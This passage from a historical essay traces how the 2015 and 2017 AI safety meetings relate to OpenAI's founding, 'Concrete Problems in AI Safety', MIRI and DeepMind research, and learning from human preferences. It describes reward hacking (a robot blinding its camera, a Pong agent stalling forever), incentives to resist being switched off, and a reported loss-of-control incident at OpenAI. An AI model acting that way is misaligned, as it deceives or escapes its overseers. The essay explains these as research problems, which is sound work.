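Another remark, apparently his, bears on Alexander's taboo. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* describes a radical shift in opinion and quotes him as saying that many people had been worried about the risks but had kept quiet "for fear of being judged". He seems to have been talking about the years before 2023. If so, many researchers were still hiding their interest long after the applause at Asilomar. Most of the field was not among the 150 or so guests who heard it.

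## What AI labs and safety researchers did after the meetings

Between the Puerto Rico conference and the end of 2017, people who attended one or both meetings helped found OpenAI, wrote the two best-known papers of early AI safety research and joined a growing safety team at DeepMind. Many of them already knew each other and worried about AI before the meetings, so their attendance alone doesn't show that FLI deserves credit for this work. Better evidence is a record that ties an event to a meeting, such as a grant number, an acknowledgement or a founder's account.

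### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with $1 billion in pledges. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-chaired it, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to become its research director. The announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reposted as *OpenAI Announced* (2015), names 19 founders, advisers and individual donors. Of these, only Musk and Sutskever had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

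Sutskever stayed in touch with FLI and spoke at its media dinner in San Francisco in June 2015, along with Stuart Russell, Murray Shanahan and Jaan Tallinn, as Conn reported. Musk later testified that he had recruited Sutskever himself, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The two men had both attended the January conference, and by December they were starting OpenAI together. But neither seems to have said that the idea came up at the conference, and Musk could easily have reached such a well-known researcher without it.

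*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a different account from Musk, who testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and that dinner led to OpenAI. Musk was also unhappy that Google's purchase of DeepMind had left him with no say in the company, which he had invested in to stay close to the technology.

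The insult may explain the timing, but Musk was already worried about AI. He had pledged $10 million to FLI six months before the party, and Metz and colleagues report that he had been thinking about the danger since about 2012, when Demis Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars.

Musk also told the story while suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so he had a reason to present the lab as a moral response to Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he wanted AI kept away from anyone trying to make money on it, and that he later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. OpenAI is not neutral either, but it has published a November 2015 email in which he wrote that the lab's planned structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that a standard company would probably be better.

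The Puerto Rico conference may have made recruiting easier, though nobody involved has said so on the record. By late 2015, a researcher could probably join a lab that talked about the dangers of AI without looking eccentric to colleagues, many of whom had signed the open letter.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The link is better documented for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that did most to bring AI safety into ordinary machine learning research. It set out five problems that researchers could start testing on existing systems. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and one at OpenAI. The other two, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were at universities, and both had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

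"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges Christiano's FLI grant and thanks nine people for detailed feedback. Four of them (Shane Legg, Sutskever, Laurent Orseau and Viktoriya Krakovna) had been in Puerto Rico, and a fifth, Peter Norvig, had been on the organising committee. This is probably the firmest written link between the 2015 meeting and later technical work, though the grant was only $50,000.

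Dario Amodei was not in Puerto Rico, but he spent part of 2015 reviewing applications for FLI's grants. Reading those AI safety proposals might well have helped him decide which problems were ready for experiments, though the paper doesn't mention his reviewing.

Amodei and colleagues called their subject "accidents", meaning harm that a designer did not intend. They illustrated all five problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot.

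**Side effects.** Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for each extra second it takes. A vase stands in the way, and going around it adds two seconds. The robot scores 10 if it knocks the vase over and 8 if it goes around. Its designer could deduct points for broken vases, but would then need deductions for damage to walls, sockets and everything else. Deducting points for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. It might be better to deduct points only for differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

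**Reward hacking.** A robot that earns points when it sees no mess can disable its own camera.

**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Its owner can't check every object, so the robot has to learn the difference from the owner's occasional answers.

**Safe exploration.** A learning system improves partly by trying things. A cleaning robot can safely try different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

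Under **distributional shift**, a robot trained on factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office dog, and be confident that it is doing well. Some of the paper's authors had seen similar overconfidence in speech recognition systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that machine learning researchers had already done a good deal of work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but less on side effects and reward hacking. The last two problems owed more to the theorists. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had discussed a version of the side effects problem in 2012, and reward hacking is a broader form of "wireheading", the theorists' word for a machine taking control of its own reward.

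Yet "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separated its work from that of the risk theorists. It listed MIRI and FHI under the heading "Futurist Community" and warned that talk of superintelligence could make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. Near the end, it cited the 2015 letter and research priorities document among other calls for work on safety, and noted that the document discussed accidents only briefly. It credited informal posts by two coauthors, Christiano and Steinhardt, with inspiring parts of the paper. Both had attended the Puerto Rico conference, so the ideas came partly from its guests, but apparently not from the text it produced.

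### MIRI's agenda for learning systems

MIRI was moving towards machine learning at the same time. In May 2016 it announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend at least a year working on systems like those already in use (MIRI, 2016). It cited progress in deep learning, reasoning that if fairly simple neural networks could do so much, something like them might lead to human-level AI. MIRI wanted to know what that would mean for safety. The announcement also attributed the new interest in "robust and beneficial" AI, a phrase from the open letter, to breakthroughs in machine learning and did not mention the conference.

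*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight problems. One was how to make a classifier detect when its training examples fit more than one answer. If every picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without one shows a sunny day, the classifier could have learned to recognise either tanks or clouds. It should therefore refer a picture of a tank in sunshine to a person for labelling.

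MIRI also wanted machines to stick to ordinary examples of a concept rather than exploit its edge cases. For example, a machine that has studied 100 burritos and has to make more of them cheaply may produce tiny ones, because a tiny burrito still counts as a burrito.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) includes a chart that matches the eight problems with those in "Concrete Problems". Several pairs are close, but the two groups had not arrived at them independently. MIRI thanked Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt for discussions, and credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas. Since Christiano helped to inspire both lists, it may be unclear in this case whether the theorists influenced the ML researchers or the other way round.

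MIRI still spent the other half of its time on its older mathematical agenda, where it expected larger results. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) predicted only "modest progress" on the new problems. In 2017 it gave the newer programme a lower priority, after most of the people working on it had moved on.

### DeepMind's safety team

DeepMind's interest in safety predated both conferences. Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Orseau, who later worked on agents that people can safely interrupt, joined DeepMind in September 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute booklet for Puerto Rico.

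The main change after 2015 was that more people worked on AI safety. By the Asilomar conference, Krakovna had joined DeepMind and Jan Leike was dividing his time between DeepMind and FHI. Both co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) with Legg, Orseau and others.

A gridworld is a tiny video game in which a program moves from square to square. In one of DeepMind's games, the quickest route to the goal involves pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. The program receives a score for reaching the goal, while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that also takes the stuck box into account. Two standard deep learning programs learned to earn a high visible score but did badly on the hidden one. The researchers expected this, since neither program had access to the hidden score, but they now had a test on which other people could try to do better.

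Some of the problems in the games came directly from "Concrete Problems", and others were simplified versions of older worries. For example, the theorists had long worried about machines that rewrite themselves, and in one game the program can drink whisky, which makes its later moves erratic.

In August 2024 the team's leaders reported that it had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year. One of those leaders was Anca Dragan, the roboticist who had argued after Asilomar that people who understood the technology should join the discussion. But growth on that scale, seven years after Asilomar and during an AI boom, probably has more to do with ChatGPT than with any conference.

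### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their first major joint technical result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to train a program to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip.

The program begins by moving roughly at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The program then trains to raise that score, people compare some of its new clips, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too.

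If the reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88 percent. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to about 84 percent. If the person picks B, training adjusts the reward model to bring the two totals closer together or reverse their order.

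With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score, on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. When the program learned from people, it never got past the first level of Q*bert. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars as well as for passing them. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

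The researchers also found an example of the problem they were trying to solve. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally forever. To prevent this, people had to keep watching the program as it changed.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had six authors, four of whom (Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei) had been at Asilomar five months earlier. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme lists all four except Legg for the same morning. The experiments were probably under way by then, so the collaboration probably did not start at the meeting. The paper's acknowledgements thank OpenAI and DeepMind and do not mention an FLI grant.

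In their paper, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems" on why a mismatch between human values and a machine's objective matters. Their method drew on research from 2011 onwards into learning from people's ratings and choices, and their main contribution was making this work with deep networks at a reasonable cost. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the minimum wage. The motive came partly from a risk theorist and the technique from machine learning, which fits the view that the two fields influenced each other.

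Training from human feedback has since become a standard step in building chatbots such as ChatGPT. Long Ouyang, who had also presented an FLI-funded project at Asilomar, was lead author on OpenAI's 2022 paper about using this training to make language models follow instructions.

### What survived from the 2015 document

The table compares the long-term problems that Russell and colleagues listed in 2015 with the two agendas of 2016, and shows what researchers had done with them by the end of 2017.

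| 2015 document | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Result by the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How learned concepts hold up in new contexts | Distributional shift | Noticing ambiguity; conservative concepts | Carried over, with experiments |
| A machine that seizes its reward signal | Reward hacking | Goals about the world, not the sensors | Recast as a fault that simple learners can have too |
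| Goals of limited scope | Side effects | Impact measures; mild optimisation | Recast |
| Learning what people value | Scalable oversight, in part | Informed oversight; human imitation | Recast as learning from people's judgements |
| A machine that accepts being switched off | A brief mention | Removing the incentive to resist | Recast at DeepMind as safe interruption |
| Proofs about self-modifying machines, decision theory, uncertainty about logic | – | – | Mostly left to MIRI |
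| Intelligence explosion | – | – | Absent from both agendas |
| – | Safe exploration | – | New, from reinforcement learning |

ML researchers seem to have kept the problems they could study by training a system. They also dropped the assumption that the machine had to be extremely intelligent. In 2015 Russell and colleagues expected "sophisticated agents" to manipulate their rewards once they became very capable and general. A year later the example was a robot that covers a mess to avoid seeing it. A student could build a simple version of that robot in a week without taking a view on superintelligence.

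Many of the risk theorists' problems were left out when ML researchers turned their concerns into experiments. Nobody could run an experiment on an intelligence explosion. "AI Safety Gridworlds" tested self-modification with a simulated agent that could drink whisky, which made it act more randomly, but this has little in common with a machine that has to prove its successor safe. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought the neglected problems were the ones most likely to matter eventually. ML researchers did not refute this view, but they mostly worked on other problems, and the field moved away from it much as it would have if they had refuted it.

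The document's economic, legal and ethical questions also persisted. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security and policy as related problems but left them to others. This probably helped make "AI safety" a narrower term than it had been in Puerto Rico.

### Other causes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out six months before the first conference. "Concrete Problems" and the preference paper both cite it, but only "Concrete Problems" cites the 2015 letter and research priorities document. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, credited the book and the conference with the interest that let MIRI expand its core research team from three to six in 2015. He added that MIRI had seen signs of growing interest in 2014 and had already planned to expand. MIRI received about $167,000 from FLI's grants in 2015, roughly a tenth of its contributions.

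In March 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go. Metz and colleagues write that most researchers had expected this to take another ten years. MIRI's new programme followed in May and "Concrete Problems" in June. Both must have been in preparation before the match, but AlphaGo's win gave readers a reason to take them seriously.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start Russell's centre at Berkeley, and in March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million. Together these grants were worth more than five times as much as FLI's 37 awards combined. In 2017, researchers who wanted to work on safety could also take salaried jobs at DeepMind or OpenAI, with computing power that no FLI grant could pay for.

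These causes are hard to separate from the meetings. Open Philanthropy staff attended the Puerto Rico conference, and contributing to FLI's competition gave the organization early experience of funding AI safety research. Some of the later funding may therefore have resulted partly from that conference.

If the meetings had not happened, OpenAI would probably still have been founded, since Musk's quarrel with Page and his loss of DeepMind did not depend on the meetings. DeepMind would still have had Legg and Orseau. Researchers were already working on learning from preferences, and someone would probably have tried it with deep networks before long. "Concrete Problems" might have appeared later, or with fewer authors from the big companies.

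The meetings probably made the most difference to university research. In 2015 few other funders would have paid two dozen AI and computer science researchers to work on safety, and Open Philanthropy estimated that some of those researchers would not have done so without the grant competition. Without the meetings, there would also have been no Asilomar principles, and so no list of endorsements for later campaigners to cite. It seems more likely that the field would have developed a year or two later than not at all, though nobody can check.

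### The coalition from 2019 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a third conference, called "Beneficial AGI 2019", in Puerto Rico in January 2019. (FLI's events listing gives the end date as 7 April, surely a mistake for January.) The title referred to artificial general intelligence, whereas the 2015 programme had confined human-level AI and superintelligence to one day. The 2019 meeting seems to have produced no letter or set of principles comparable to the earlier ones.

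In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a letter calling on labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. FLI quoted the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI and complained that such planning was not happening. No later event has a clearer link to Asilomar, although FLI had organised both texts and was in effect citing itself.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FLI did not organise the statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was still an undergraduate during the Asilomar conference. In 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support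 for it.

The table follows five people who had all spoken at Asilomar.

| | 2015 letter | Pause, 2023 | Extinction risk, 2023 | Prohibition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| Demis Hassabis | Signed | – | Signed | – |
| Yann LeCun | Signed | – | – | – |

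The heads of the leading AI companies said that AI might kill everyone, but they would not sign a demand that they stop building it. Altman and Amodei, who had both attended Asilomar, made the same choices as Hassabis in 2023 and 2025. Altman said the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. That may have been his honest view, though it also suited his interests. Employees did not always take the same position as their employers. Krakovna, for example, signed the pause letter while working for DeepMind.

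LeCun refused to sign the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. Tom Dietterich objected to its frightening rhetoric and weak policy proposals. Yudkowsky also refused to sign, writing in TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Three of the four men had signed the 2015 letter, and the fourth, Altman, joined the discussions at Asilomar two years later. They had been able to agree because the texts did not require anyone to give something up in order to take a risk seriously. Most of the disagreements that appeared in 2023 were old. Of the five, only Bengio had changed his views, which he attributed to ChatGPT.

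### The labs and Race Avoidance

Under the Race Avoidance principle, teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The companies' own history fits poorly with this principle. Each founder could argue that a more careful competitor would make the world safer, but each new company added to the competition. Musk co-founded OpenAI because he did not trust Google with AI. In 2021 Amodei and about 15 colleagues founded Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI's leadership over its commercial direction. Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause.

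In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to make any adjustment public. Disclosing an adjustment is better than quietly dropping a safeguard, but the policy still means that one company's carelessness can become a reason for another to relax its requirements, which the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety was supposed to prevent.

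The companies have also cooperated. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. This was a real step for two direct rivals, and close to what the attendees at Asilomar had endorsed. But the models were already public, so the tests could not affect the decisions to release them.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute newsletter of 1 August 2026 reported a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and an appeal by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for an option to slow down. FLI campaigns for a slowdown and so had good reason to feature the appeal, but the employees' request still strongly suggests that they thought their companies had no good way to slow down.
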